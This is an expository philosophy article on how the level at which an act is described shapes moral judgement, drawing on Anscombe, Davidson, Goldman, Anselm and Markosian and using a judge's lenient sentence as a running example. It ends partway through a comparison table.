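# Act description in ethics: how the level at which an action is described affects moral judgement

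## What does it mean to describe one act at different levels?

An act description is a phrase for what somebody did. Nearly every act has many true descriptions, and the same act can look right under one, wrong under another, and of no moral interest under a third.

Suppose the law allows five to ten years in prison for a theft, and a judge who feels compassion for a thief gives him five. Several descriptions of what she did are true at once. She moved a pen. She signed an order and, by signing it, passed sentence. She applied the law, since five years is within the range. She spared the thief some years that she could have made him serve. She also treated him more lightly than other thieves in the same court, who got seven or eight years for much the same offence. Someone who hears only that she applied the law will probably form a different opinion of her from someone who hears only that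 she went easier on this man than the court did on the others.

### Tokens, types and descriptions

An act-token is a particular act by a particular agent at a particular time, such as what the judge did at her bench that morning. An act-type is a kind of act, such as signing, sentencing or lying, to which many tokens can belong. A description is the words a speaker uses to place a token under a type.

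Tokens of one type can differ enormously. Miller (1975), in *Intentions and Consequences*, a doctoral thesis on how to describe actions, gives the example of signing one's name. By signing, a person can give a fan an autograph, endorse a cheque, issue a reprieve or issue a death warrant. These are many tokens of one type, whereas the judge's act is a single token of many types.

Not every true answer to "What is he doing?" describes the same act, though. Miller borrows from the philosopher Eric D'Arcy a test pilot who could truthfully reply that he is holding the joystick, smoking a cigarette, or testing a new jet. The cigarette has nothing to do with the test, and it seems more natural to say that the pilot is doing two things at once. Holding the joystick is different, because he tests the jet partly by holding it. This is the by-relation, the link between two descriptions when the agent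 does one thing by doing the other, as in turning on a light by pressing a switch. The judge signs the order by moving her pen and passes sentence by signing the order. The relation has a direction: she does not move her pen by passing sentence. (Ordinary speech counts all this as one act; philosophers disagree about whether it is.)

Some links of this sort are causal, as when pressing the switch causes the light to go on. The judge's signature does not cause a sentence in that way. Signing the order counts as passing sentence because of her office and the rules of the court, so a clerk who signed the same sheet would sentence nobody. J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher whom Miller credits with giving the question its familiar form, had such cases in mind when he asked whether we should say that a man said "Done" or that he accepted an offer.

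### Four ways in which descriptions differ

We can distinguish four ways in which descriptions of an act can differ. This division is only for exposition and is not an established taxonomy. Two real descriptions will often differ in several of these ways at once.

In the sense already discussed, a description's level is its position in a chain of things a person does by doing other things. "Moved a pen" comes near the beginning of the chain, "passed sentence" comes later, and "kept a man in prison for five years" comes later still.

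A description is more general the more detail it leaves out. The judge sentenced a thief; more generally, she sentenced an offender; more generally still, she carried out a public duty. More specifically, she sentenced a thief to five years, on a Tuesday, out of compassion. No by-relation holds here, since she did not sentence an offender by sentencing a thief. Miller cites Nicholas Rescher's catalogue of the elements a description may include or omit, among them the time, the means, the manner, the aim and the agent's state of mind. Which of them a speaker omits can matter a good deal. For example, "sentenced a thief to five years" leaves out the compassion that makes the case interesting.

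Descriptions also differ in scope, since some cover one decision and others cover a practice of deciding. "She gave this thief five years" describes a single decision. "She gives the minimum whenever she pities the offender" describes a pattern across many decisions, and this thief's sentence is one instance of it. Scope is distinct from generality, though the two are easily confused. "She sentenced an offender" is a general description, but a single decision is enough to make it true, whereas no single decision amounts to a practice. "She treated one thief more lightly than others" also depends on facts from outside the courtroom. If every other thief had also got five years, it would be false, even though the judge would have done nothing different at her bench.

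Finally, descriptions differ in evaluative content. "Gave him five years" is fairly neutral, "spared him" leans towards approval, and "let him off" leans towards disapproval. Austin's example was the choice between saying that a man took a woman's money and that he robbed her. Saying "robbed" condemns the act, but it also tells us that the money was not a gift. Such words express what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* contrasts "cowardly" with the thin term "wrong". Someone who learns that an act was cowardly learns much more about what happened than someone who learns only that it was wrong. Removing the evaluation from a description can therefore also remove some of the facts.

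The phrase "level of description" covers the first three of these differences: how far along the chain a description is, how general it is, and how wide its scope is. Evaluative content varies independently of level. If one person says that the judge gave a thief five years and another says that she let a thief off with five years, they describe her act at the same level but already disagree about it.

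### The man at the pump

The best-known example of an act with many descriptions comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down, working a pump that fills the cistern of a house. In God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, someone has contaminated the source with a cumulative poison whose effects go unnoticed until it is too late to cure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* presents the case as a series of questions about why the man does each thing. He is moving his arm to operate the pump, operating the pump to pump water, pumping water to poison the people in the house, and poisoning them because he wants them dead for the sake of world peace.

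Each answer up to the poisoning gives a further description of what the man is now doing and his reason for doing what the previous description mentions. His pumping, for example, explains why he is moving his arm. He is also clicking out a steady rhythm and throwing a funny shadow on the rock behind him, but these descriptions don't belong to this order of reasons. If someone asked why he was making that shadow, he might say that he had no idea he was making one.

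On Anscombe's test, an act is intentional under a description if the question "Why are you doing that?", understood as a request for a reason, applies to the act under that description. The question does not apply if the agent replies that he didn't know he was doing it, or that he merely noticed himself doing it. It does apply if he replies "No particular reason", because he accepts that he could have had one. We therefore have to say how we are describing an act before we can classify it as intentional or unintentional. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oedipus intentionally strikes a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally strikes his father.

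The judge's act is also intentional under some descriptions and not others. She signs, sentences and spares intentionally. If she never thought about what other thieves get, she treats this one more lightly than others, but not intentionally. She may still be responsible for doing so. In *God and the Good Life*, the test for responsibility is whether the agent knew, or should have known, that the description was true of what he was doing. A judge should presumably know what sentence her own court usually gives for theft.

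Anscombe came to these questions through a dispute over an honorary degree. In May 1956 the governing body of Oxford University considered awarding one to Harry Truman, who as President of the United States had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anscombe opposed it because she held that Truman was guilty of mass murder. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, recounts that the censor of St Catherine's, an Oxford official, replied that you cannot make a man responsible just because "his signature is at the foot of the order". On Wiseman's account, Anscombe thought the remark not worth examining but soon found that people meant it. Wiseman traces *Intention*, published the following year, to this dispute, because an ethics that forbids certain kinds of act outright needs a way to tell what kind of act a given act is.

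The pump example shows where the censor went wrong. Cremaschi's *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions* lists descriptions of what Truman did, from depositing a few drops of ink on a sheet, through signing a document, to killing two hundred thousand innocent people. The first two are true. But Truman signed because he wanted the bombs dropped, and he wanted them dropped because the destruction of the two cities was to make Japan surrender. The killing was therefore a step between his signature and the surrender he wanted. Signing may also have blunted his pen nib, but that was not a step towards surrender, and the defence works only if the deaths are treated as the same kind of side effect.

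This is a strong reply to "he only signed a piece of paper", but it doesn't answer any other defence of Truman. Someone who holds that the bombing prevented a still bloodier invasion can accept every description on Cremaschi's list. To get from killing to murder, Anscombe needed two more premises: that the victims were innocent, and that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. Much of her speech defended the first premise.

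### The accordion effect

In 1965, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way a description of an act can stretch to include its results or shrink to leave them out. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, repeats his example, in which Peter opens a door, the noise startles Paul, and Paul has a heart attack and dies. One can say that Peter opened a door and this caused Paul's death, that he startled Paul and this caused the death, or simply that he killed Paul. Each description counts more of the results as part of what Peter did, although his movement at the door is the same in all three.

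Unlike Anscombe's series of "Why?" questions, the accordion effect doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. The accordion effect lets us describe what he did as turning on the light or as alerting the burglar. Anscombe's questions go only as far as turning on the light, because he had no reason for alerting the burglar.

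Miller shows that a person who causes something by his act has not always done that thing, although a generous reading of Feinberg would let us say he has. A mobster who threatens the jurors may cause a defendant's acquittal, but he does not acquit anyone, because only the jury has the authority to acquit. If Jones frightens Smith into breaking a window, Smith is the one who breaks it. To cover such cases, Miller adopts a principle from Ruth Macklin: when a second person acts intentionally in between, the second act is that person's, even if the first person brought it about. So if the thief comes out after five years and steals again in the sixth, a critic can say that the judge let him out in time to do it, but not that the judge stole.

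The limit also applies to Truman, who did not fly the plane. By Macklin's principle, one should perhaps say that he had the people of Hiroshima killed, and that the crew killed them. Ordinary speech is less strict, and people will say that a general destroyed a town he never entered. The stricter wording makes very little moral difference. Miller distinguishes being the author of an act from being answerable for it, and a person who orders a killing can be fully answerable for it even though someone else carried it out.

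Feinberg tied the accordion effect to vocabulary. English has the verb "kill" for causing a death but no verb for causing an accident, so on his account the effect does not apply when a driver runs a stop light and causes an accident. Davidson dropped this restriction and held that agents cause whatever their actions cause. According to Fockner, the two differ because Feinberg was analysing verbs to find the causation hidden in them, while Davidson was building longer descriptions out of shorter ones. Davidson's version is more useful for moral purposes, since the lack of a verb is no reason to ignore the accident.

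### Why a verdict needs a description

Moral principles such as "do not kill the innocent", "apply the law" and "treat like cases alike" refer to types of act, not to particular people or times. To apply a principle to an act-token, somebody must first say which type the token belongs to, and it belongs to many. The five-year sentence satisfies "apply the law", but it may violate "treat like cases alike" if the other thieves really were like this one. The same act falls under no moral principle when it is described only as the movement of a pen.

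Miller takes from Kant the case of a man who lies to save a friend's life. "He told a lie" and "he saved a life" are both true, and there is a presumption against lying and in favour of saving a life. The philosopher Arthur Cody doubted that praise and blame could be just if they depended on which true description we happened to choose, and he even denied that an act has more than one.

Few have followed him. Philosophers usually try to find a way to tell which of the true descriptions are relevant, meaning that they bear on whether the act is right or wrong. Miller proposes only that a correct description must be true and must not mislead the person who hears it. This rules out "she moved a pen" as an answer to someone who asks what the judge did to the thief. It is less helpful for choosing between "she applied the law" and "she treated one thief more lightly than others". Either description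 alone would give the hearer a false idea of the case, and a hearer who has both must still decide which principle to apply.

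## Is there one act under many descriptions, or are there many acts?

We ordinarily speak of the judge's signing, sentencing and sparing as one act. Philosophers have disagreed about this since Anscombe asked how many actions the man at the pump performs when he moves his arm, operates the pump, replenishes the water supply and poisons the household. In *Actions and Other Events*, Pfeifer (1989) calls those who answer "one" unifiers and those who answer "four" multipliers. Other writers call the two positions coarse-grained and fine-grained theories of action.

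### One event

Anscombe held that there is one act under many descriptions. When the man moves his arm with his fingers round the pump handle, that movement is, in these circumstances, both operating the pump and poisoning the household. The wider circumstances let us say more about the movement, but the man doesn't have to do anything extra.

Davidson agreed, and he was more definite about what the one act is: a movement of the agent's body. On his theory the judge's sentencing of the thief is the movement of her hand. To call it "sentencing" is to describe the movement by the legal rules that give it its effect, much as to call a movement a "killing" is to describe it by the death it caused. Davidson also proposed a test for when two descriptions refer to the same event, which Pfeifer writes out roughly as follows:

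x = y if and only if, for every z, (z caused x ↔ z caused y) and (x caused z ↔ y caused z).

In words, events are identical when they have exactly the same causes and the same effects.

A seminar handout, *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), compares acts with physical objects. Someone may say that he is typing on "the laptop" or on "the computer on my desk", and nobody infers that there are two machines. The coarse-grained theory also explains simply why signing and sentencing are so closely connected, by treating them as one act. It keeps the number of acts small too, and it does seem odd that a man could perform a dozen actions just by flipping a switch.

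### One act for each property

Alvin Goldman, the best-known defender of the fine-grained theory, accepted the odd result that a person can perform several acts with one movement. His 1994 article *Action and Crime* compares an act-token, or particular act, to the whiteness of a particular sheet of paper. That whiteness is distinct from whiteness in general, which other sheets share, and from the sheet itself, which is also square. Goldman holds that each act-token, like the sheet's whiteness, is an instance of exactly one property. Signing and sentencing are different properties, since a clerk can sign without sentencing anybody. So the judge's signing and her sentencing are two acts, though she did both with one stroke of the pen. By the same reasoning, saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly are two acts.

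Goldman replied to two objections from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who had defended the coarse-grained theory in *Act and Crime*. Moore objected that Goldman's way of counting acts would make even the laziest people very busy. Goldman replied that how busy people are depends on the energy and attention they spend, not on how many acts they perform. Moore also objected that if John kisses Mary once, tenderly and on the cheek, Goldman must count several kisses. Goldman answered that there is only one instance of the type "kissing", because "kissing tenderly" is a different type with its own instance. This gives the right number of kisses, but it requires him to say that John's kissing Mary tenderly is not an instance of kissing.

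*Acts and Embodiment* (Fine, 2022) raises a harder problem for the fine-grained view, which Fine himself holds. Once Smith has fired the fatal shot, he need do nothing more to kill Jones, yet the view counts the killing as a further act. A fine-grained theorist therefore needs to explain how the two acts are related. Causation does not explain it, because when a man flips a switch, his flipping it causes the light to go on but does not cause his act of turning on the light.

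Goldman's answer is level-generation, his term for the by-relation when it holds between act-tokens. He distinguishes four kinds:

- Causal generation: an act has an effect, and because of the effect the agent has done something further. A man flips a switch, the light goes on, and so he has turned on the light.
- Conventional generation: a rule or convention makes one act count as another, as when moving a chess piece counts as checkmating an opponent.
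- Simple generation: some other fact does the same work. John jumps 18 feet, Jim has jumped only 15, and so John has outjumped Jim.
- Augmentation generation: the further act is the same act with more detail, as going for a run at a certain speed is to going for a run.

These relations arrange the acts in a tree. The root is a basic act, which the agent does not do by doing anything else. The judge's basic act is moving her hand. The movement leaves ink on the paper, so it causally generates writing her name. By convention, writing her name generates signing the order, and signing the order generates sentencing the thief. Sentencing him generates, by augmentation, sentencing him to five years.

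The tree branches from there. Giving the thief five years conventionally generates applying the law, because the statute allows five to ten. It simply generates sparing him some years in prison, because the judge could have given him ten, and treating him more lightly than other thieves, because they got seven or eight. If he feels relief when he hears the sentence, giving him five years also causally generates relieving him. Acts on separate branches need not generate each other. For example, the judge does not apply the law by treating this thief more lightly than others.

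Augmentation fits the scheme badly, since nobody would say that she sentenced him to five years by sentencing him. Goldman notes that the philosopher Jonathan Bennett saw no use for augmentation in analysing the by-relation. Fine builds further acts differently, by combining an act with a property it has. Smith's act of killing, for example, is his act of shooting combined with the property of being a killing. This combination exists whenever the shooting exists and has that property, so Smith needs to do nothing more once the shot has proved fatal.

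### The argument from Leibniz's law

Leibniz's law is the principle that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. Goldman's main strategy is to take two acts that a coarse-grained theorist says are the same and find something true of one but false of the other.

Suppose Ned puts Dolly to sleep by playing the piano, and his playing also wakes Molly in another room. His playing causes Molly to wake, but his putting Dolly to sleep apparently does not. So the two are not the same act.

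The argument also works with causes. John, tense after a quarrel with his wife, answers the telephone with a very loud "hello". His tension is a cause of his saying it loudly but not of his saying it, since he would have said it anyway. Likewise, the judge's compassion helped cause her to sentence the thief to five years, but she would have sentenced him without it. By Davidson's own test, each case would then involve two events.

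Moore replies that some true sentences merely sound odd. If we call a flood "the most discussed event of the decade" and add that it caused more discussion than any other event, what we say is true but sounds odd because we have repeated ourselves. Goldman points out that "Ned's putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly" repeats nothing. Unless something else explains why it sounds wrong, the natural explanation is that it is false.

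A more promising reply is that one event can have several facets, each with its own causes. In Fred Dretske's example, a driver's tug on the steering wheel explains the car's direction, while his pressing hard on the accelerator explains its speed. Similarly, compassion might explain the length of the sentence without explaining the sentencing. Goldman answers that the thing with causes is this car's moving in this direction, not a direction in general, and that this is the kind of fine-grained item he had been calling an event. He seems to be right, but his point also narrows the dispute. Both sides now accept a single bodily movement and many fine-grained items connected with it, and they disagree about which of these to call acts.

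Goldman also argues from the word "by". Suppose Jasper moves his queen, thereby checkmates his opponent, and thereby gives him a heart attack. Jasper gave him the heart attack by checkmating him. If giving the heart attack were the same act as moving the queen, Jasper would also have moved the queen by checkmating him, when in fact he checkmated him by moving the queen. Norvin Richards objected that a one-way relation like this doesn't require two things. Gerald Ford was the most powerful American by virtue of being President, and not the reverse, although the President and the most powerful American were the same man. Goldman replied that Ford's being President and his being the most powerful American are two states of affairs. Whether this reply helps depends on whether acts are more like the states of affairs or more like the man, which is what the two sides dispute.

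Coarse-grained theorists have a better reply when the property is being intentional. Smith may shoot intentionally but kill Jones unintentionally. Simchen (2023), in *Acts and Morals*, quotes Anscombe's answer that this is no more a contradiction than Socrates' being taller than Theaetetus but not taller than Plato. An act is intentional in relation to a description, as a man is tall in relation to another man. Fine doubts that "intentional" works this way. If the mayor is secretly a murderer, police looking for the murderer are in one sense looking for the mayor and in another sense not. By contrast, there is no sense in which "Smith's act of killing Jones was intentional" is true merely because Smith meant to shoot. Fine concludes that the word "killing" determines which act we are talking about. His argument relies a good deal on intuitions about what English sentences can mean.

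### The time of a killing

Suppose a queen moves her hand to poison a man on Monday, and he dies on Wednesday. If the killing lasted until Wednesday, it went on longer than the hand movement, so by Leibniz's law the two are different acts. A coarse-grained theorist therefore has to say that the killing was over on Monday.

Each date for the killing sounds wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out that if the killing was over on Monday, the victim died two days after the queen killed him. If it lasted until Wednesday and the queen died on Tuesday, she was still killing him when she was dead. Moore prefers Monday, holding that the act was complete then but became a killing only on Wednesday, when it acquired the property of having caused a death. A child similarly becomes the eldest only when a second child is born. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, reports that he replaced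 his own first solution with another in 1985.

Goldman is willing to date the killing to Monday, when the hand moves. A killing is a causing of death, and the causing plausibly takes place at the time of the movement. Two acts can happen at the same time without being the same act, so the earlier date does not refute his view that the killing and the movement are separate acts. Fine reaches the same result by giving an act the time and place of the simpler act from which it is built. According to Goldman, courts go by the time of the bodily movement when they ask whether a murderer intended to kill at the time of the act, and by the time of death when they apply a statute of limitations.

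### Acts that have other acts as parts

The later date fits a middle view, which Ulatowski (2008), in *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?*, associates with Irving Thalberg, Thomson and Carl Ginet. On this view, some acts are sequences of events that include a bodily action and some of its effects. The killing includes both the movement of the queen's hand and the death. The movement is therefore part of the killing, as a kitchen is part of a house, rather than identical with the killing or wholly separate from it.

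This works better for killing than for sentencing. Whether the judge treated the thief more lightly than others depends partly on what the court did to them, perhaps years before, and those earlier sentences are hardly parts of her act. Monroe Beardsley, in *Actions and Events* (1975), counted causally generated acts as distinct and acts related in Goldman's other three ways as the same. Signing, sentencing and treating the thief more lightly would then be one act, and relieving him would be another. To hold this view, Beardsley had to give up the common assumption that a true causal statement stays true however we describe the events in it.

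McCann (1983), in *Individuating Actions*, proposes keeping both fine-grained and coarser actions. Ginet thinks the dispute is verbal, because ordinary talk gives each theory some support. Ulatowski tested how people count acts and found that their answers seemed to vary with how good or bad the consequences were.

### Cody's doubt

Arthur Cody questioned the contrast between an act and its descriptions, which the coarse-grained theory needs. We understand how one thing can have several descriptions when at most one of them is true, as when witnesses disagree, or when each is partial and we can join them into a longer one. But philosophers who speak of one act under many descriptions want the descriptions to be all true and to remain different. Cody could not find a way to conceive of an act in contrast with such descriptions, and he concluded, with some hesitation, that we can conceive of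 different actions only through different true descriptions. In a later paper, *Is 'human action' A category?*, he could not find even a satisfactory assumption about what kind of thing the term "human action" refers to.

"She moved her hand" is one more description of what the judge did, so replying that the act is the movement of her hand doesn't help. But we can refer to an act without saying what kind of act it is, for example as "what she did just after ten o'clock", and then ask what else is true of it. It is also unclear why the descriptions can't be combined. "The judge gave the thief five years, which was within the law and less than others got" is a single longer description, and it leaves us just as unsure whether she did wrong.

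### What the dispute changes in ethics

Suppose that it is right to apply the law and wrong to treat like offenders differently. A coarse-grained theorist will say that the judge performed one act, which satisfies a principle under one description and breaks a principle under another. He must then say which description determines whether she should have done it. A fine-grained theorist will say that she performed a right act and a wrong one. But she did both by giving the thief five years, and she needed to know whether to give him that sentence. The theorist still has to say which act on the tree determines the answer. Someone who thinks that acts have parts must decide how much of the sequence to judge.

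The question of relevance therefore remains on every view. *Action and Aberration* helps to explain why by distinguishing the things a person does from her actions. If the judge sentences the thief by signing an order, everyone agrees that she has done two things, and the disagreement is about whether there are also two actions. Moral principles forbid or require things that people do, and the number of those is the same on either theory.

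Fine-grained theorists can describe some cases more simply. Goldman imagines owing two dollars to Smith, who loves two-dollar bills, and repaying him with one. Repaying Smith was a duty, but giving him that bill was more than duty required. A coarse-grained theorist can say that a single act was required in one respect and generous in another, and this seems to leave nothing out.

Goldman also cites an unpublished paper by Holly Smith on how moral status passes from one act to another on a tree. An utterance is not wrong in itself, but if it generates a lie it may inherit the lie's wrongness. If the speaker's breath also frightens away a mosquito, frightening the mosquito is on a separate branch and does not inherit the wrongness. This account is useful when we already know which act is wrong. The judge's five-year sentence generates both applying the law and treating like offenders differently,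 so it would inherit rightness from one and wrongness from the other, and we can't tell from the tree which prevails.

### Counting offences

The number of acts might still affect how guilty someone is. Pfeifer repeats Beardsley's example, taken from a newspaper report, of a New Jersey woman who shot her boyfriend. She got ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon, and seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the two possessions could be distinct crimes, each deserving its own punishment, if they were one action.

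Moore and Goldman debated the same problem in relation to double jeopardy, the American constitutional rule against trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence. Goldman contends that "offence" here must mean a token. A drunk driver who speeds on the wrong side of the road commits three offences with one bodily action, so an offence cannot be a coarse-grained act. He also uses Moore's case in which Smith kills Jones and Long with a single shot. Both philosophers think Smith deserves more punishment than if he had killed only Jones, but on Moore's theory there is only one act, and apparently only one wrongful type, killing. Moore therefore divides the types by victim, so that the act belongs to two of them, killing Jones and killing Long. Goldman finds it more natural to say that Smith committed two offences.

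Goldman has the opposite difficulty, because his theory can yield too many offences. A single punch may be both battery and aggravated battery, and courts should not punish it as both. His solution is that courts should not punish someone for both a greater offence and a lesser one included in it when both come from the same basic act, the one at the root of the tree.

Each of them can therefore reach the accepted results by adding a rule to his theory. In his reply, *More on 'Act and Crime'*, Moore sets the metaphysics of action aside when deciding punishment. He argues that punishment should be proportionate to desert, so a court should count the wrongs a person has done rather than the act-tokens. He still uses the metaphysics for other legal questions, such as whether sleepwalking is an action and when and where a crime took place.

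Simchen thinks the number of acts matters more than this. In Simchen's example, Jane wobbles a handrail to topple a man from a footbridge. She has two purposes: that his fall will shut down the track and so stop a runaway trolley, and that his body will stop the trolley if the shutdown fails. On Fine's theory she has performed two impermissible acts, and her record looks twice as bad as that of someone who had only one of the purposes. Simchen imagines Fine replying that the two acts share a basis, so their wrongness shouldn't be added together, just as we don't add the weight of a statue to the weight of its bronze. But sometimes we do want to add, as when a reckless driver kills several members of a family. Simchen argues that no general rule can settle in advance when to add, and cites California's penal code, which forbids punishing one act under more than one provision, as evidence that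 the one-act view fits our practice better.

A one-act theorist also has to account for the driver who killed the family. Simchen suggests that there may be good moral and legal reasons for treating one act of driving as if it were several killings. If so, those reasons determine how many wrongs the driver did, whatever the number of acts. The same applies to the judge. If nine other thieves got longer sentences, Goldman's tree can include nine acts, each of treating this thief more lightly than one of the others. Whether the judge did nine wrongs, one or none depends on whether each of the nine has a complaint of his own, and Davidson would have to ask that too.

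## How can one act be just under one description and merciful under another?

Counting acts does not show whether the judge who gave the thief five years was just, merciful or both. If justice means giving people what they deserve, and mercy means treating them less harshly than they deserve, it seems no sentence can be both. Yet people often praise a judge for a sentence that was both just and merciful.

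### Anselm's puzzle

In *Proslogium*, a meditation addressed to God, the eleventh-century monk Anselm asks how God can justly give everlasting life to someone who deserves eternal death. He can't resolve the problem by denying that God is just or that God is compassionate, because he holds that God is whatever it is better to be than not to be, and he thinks this includes both.

Anselm first derives mercy from goodness. Someone who is good to both the righteous and the wicked is better than someone good only to the righteous, and someone who both punishes and spares the wicked is better than someone who only punishes them. Nothing can be better than God, so God must sometimes spare the wicked. Anselm adds that there is no goodness without justice, so mercy that flows from goodness can't be opposed to justice. He also argues more briefly that if God spared the wicked unjustly, he ought not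 to spare them, and it would be impious to suppose that God does what he ought not to do. This shorter argument is valid, but it assumes that God does right when he spares the wicked and doesn't explain how sparing them could be just.

In the next chapter, Anselm explains that it is just for God to punish the wicked because this fits what they deserve. It is also just for God to spare them, he writes, because this fits God's own goodness, although it doesn't fit what they deserve. "Just" therefore works rather like "tall" in Anscombe's comparison, because an act can, without contradiction, be just in relation to one thing and not another.

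Anselm adds that punishing is also just in relation to God's nature, because someone who repays both good and evil as they deserve is more just than someone who repays only the good. Punishment is therefore just in both relations, while sparing is just only in relation to God's nature, because the sinner who escapes punishment hasn't received what he deserves.

Mann (2018), in *Anselm on divine justice and mercy*, reads this as a perspectival solution, in which the verdict on an act varies with the standpoint. Mann reconstructs the solution sympathetically but thinks that some of Anselm's principles need changing or dropping, and that important questions remain unanswered. Sadler (2006), in *Mercy and Justice in St. Anselm's Proslogion*, holds that we can grasp the harmony of the two attributes without fully comprehending it. Vendsel (2017), in *The Quality of Mercy is Not Strained*, allows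 that one might still ask how God can set aside what justice demands for the wicked. He admits that replying that justice also demands mercy does less to answer the question than to concede that the demands of justice conflict.

The main weakness seems to be that the distinction gives no basis for deciding which relation should prevail. The same sparing can be both "just" and "not just", but God still has to spare the sinner or punish him. According to Vendsel, Anselm's answer is that either choice would be right. God must spare some of the wicked and punish others, but he is free to choose which. Anselm himself says that no reasoning can grasp why God saves one person and condemns another who is just as wicked. A believer may be able to accept this about God, but most people would find it intolerable in a judge. If the court told the thieves who got seven or eight years that no reason could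 be given for another thief's five, they could fairly complain.

Anselm later offered a different kind of solution in *Cur Deus Homo*. As Vendsel summarises it, sinners have taken from God an honour that they can't repay, because they already owe him all the honour they could offer. Christ's life and death, which nobody owed, pay the debt for them, so God can spare them without any loss to justice. This account adds a fact, the payment, instead of describing the sparing in relation to something else, and nothing similar is available to the judge. Moloney (2017), in *The Mirror of Justice*, considers this account better than the first.

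### What makes an act merciful

The example of the judge who may give a thief anything from five to ten years comes from Markosian's *Two Puzzles About Mercy* (2013). Markosian assumes, as Anselm did, that justice is done when people get what they deserve. He was also struck by how much philosophers disagree about particular cases, since one may offer as a clear example of mercy what another thinks is clearly not mercy.

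To test cases he imagines a "Mercy Court". The person who claims to have shown mercy must persuade the person who supposedly received it, and a truth serum prevents any false statement. To have a chance of winning, she must be able to say that she could have treated him more harshly and that she chose not to out of compassion for him. Markosian turns this into a schema. One person, x, is merciful to another, y, if and only if x has two alternative acts, A and B, such that:

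1. x performs A;
2. B would have harmed y more than A does;
3. compassion for y moves x to choose A over B; and
4. x could have performed B, in some sense of "could" that the analysis must supply.

If the judge had given the thief five years because the prison was full, she would have spared him some years in prison but would not have met the third condition for mercy. Anselm's God would not meet it either. Anselm argues that God has no passions and so feels no compassion, and that we call him compassionate because we experience the effects of compassion when he saves us. "Compassionate" is thus another word that Anselm applies in one relation and withholds in another.

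The theories differ over the fourth condition. It can't mean only that B was physically possible, because then nearly every compassionate act would be merciful. Nor can it mean that B would have been to x's advantage. In one of Markosian's cases, Smith is aiming a rifle at her rival Jones and knows that she would profit from killing him and would never be caught. She lets him live because she feels sorry for him, but this is not an act of mercy.

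### Three attempts at the fourth condition

A natural proposal, which Markosian calls the desert analysis, is that treatment is merciful only if an available harsher treatment would have been at least as close to what the person deserves. If the thief deserves exactly seven years and the judge gives him five out of compassion, she is merciful, because she could have given him the harsher sentence he deserved. But she is also unjust, because he gets two years less than he deserves. If he deserves exactly five years, the sentence is just, but she shows him no mercy, because every harsher sentence would have been further from what he deserved.

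The same is true whatever figure we choose. A just sentence imposes exactly the deserved penalty, so no harsher sentence can be equally close to that penalty. If each offence deserves exactly one penalty, then no sentence is both just and merciful on the desert analysis.

H. Scott Hestevold rejected that proviso. He held that an offender may have a disjunctive desert, a set of penalties of different severity, any one of which would be enough for what he did. A thief might deserve five years, or six, or any other number up to ten. On Hestevold's analysis, an act is merciful if one person gives the offender one of these penalties and someone else would have given him a harsher one from the same set. The judge's five-year sentence is then just, because five years is one of the penalties the thief deserves, and it is also merciful if someone else would have given him ten. Every merciful act is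 just on this analysis, because the penalty given is always one that the offender deserves.

This solution fits how many people think about punishment, since hardly anyone believes that a theft deserves seven years and not seven years and a week. Markosian objects that it makes mercy depend on the existence of such a set. If the thief deserves ten years and nothing else, and the judge gives him five out of compassion, Hestevold must deny that this is mercy. Markosian also describes a soldier who holds a sword to the throat of a disarmed enemy and, out of compassion, lets him go. He thinks this is merciful even if the enemy deserved to live, whereas on Hestevold's analysis it is merciful only if death was one of the things the enemy deserved. Markosian expects Hestevold to disagree with him about both cases.

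Hestevold's solution is also limited because it considers only what each thief deserves, taken by himself. If five, seven and eight years are all deserved, then none of the thieves in this court got more than he deserved, but those who got eight can still ask why they did not get five. The range of penalties in the statute also may not match the set of deserved penalties. The law fixes what the judge may do, and legislators can set either end of the range too severe or too mild.

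Markosian proposes what he calls the flexible analysis. Its fourth condition is that A and B are both permissible, in the sense of "permissible" set by the context in which we are speaking. Lawyers discussing the judge will probably have legal permissibility in mind. The law permitted both five years and ten, so they can truly say that she was merciful. If moral saints are discussing her, and ten years would have been morally wrong, they can truly say that she wasn't merciful, since she only refrained from doing something wrong.

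On this analysis, a prison sentence can be both just and merciful because we measure justice and mercy by different standards. If the thief deserves exactly five years, a five-year sentence is not merciful on the desert analysis. On the present analysis, it is just by the standard of desert and, in the lawyers' conversation, merciful by the standard of law. This is close to Anselm's idea that a word can apply to an act in one relation and not in another, but it doesn't rely on special facts about God.

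Markosian requires A to be permissible as well as B because of a case in which Carla murders a physicist so that her sister Betty will get the Nobel Prize instead. Carla acts out of compassion, and Betty would have been worse off otherwise, yet the murder isn't an act of mercy towards Betty. The requirement has an odd result when the judge gives the thief three years, which the law forbids, because most people would probably call this sentence merciful. Markosian replies that lawyers choosing a Judge of the Year should not call it merciful, because the judge broke the law, but that moral saints should if three years was morally permissible. He thinks the illegal sentence seems merciful at first because we usually have morality in mind.

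The flexible analysis explains the disagreements well. George Rainbolt described a Nazi doctor whose job is to torture children and who spares one out of pity. Rainbolt thought this was clearly mercy, and Markosian thought it clearly wasn't. On the flexible analysis, Rainbolt was asking what was normal in the doctor's situation, and Markosian was asking what was morally permissible. Sometimes the context doesn't determine which notion is relevant, and then there is no fact about whether the act was merciful.

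Markosian admits that he has no complete theory of how a context picks out a notion of permissibility. This matters more for ethics than for the meaning of "mercy", because a person who wants to know what to think of the judge has to decide whether law, morality or desert is the standard to use, and she can't settle that by checking which conversation she is in. Markosian's argument against the rival explanation, that people have different concepts of mercy, is also rather weak. He rejects it mostly because it would be depressing to find that we have been talking past one another.

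### The comparison in each description

All these analyses treat mercy as a comparison between what happened and something that did not happen. The other descriptions of the judge's act are also comparisons, but they compare the five years with different things.

| Description | What it compares the five years with | Value it brings forward |
|---|---|---|
| She applied the law | The range in the statute, five to ten years | Legality |
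| She gave him what he deserved | The penalty, or set of penalties, that his theft deserves | Justice as desert |
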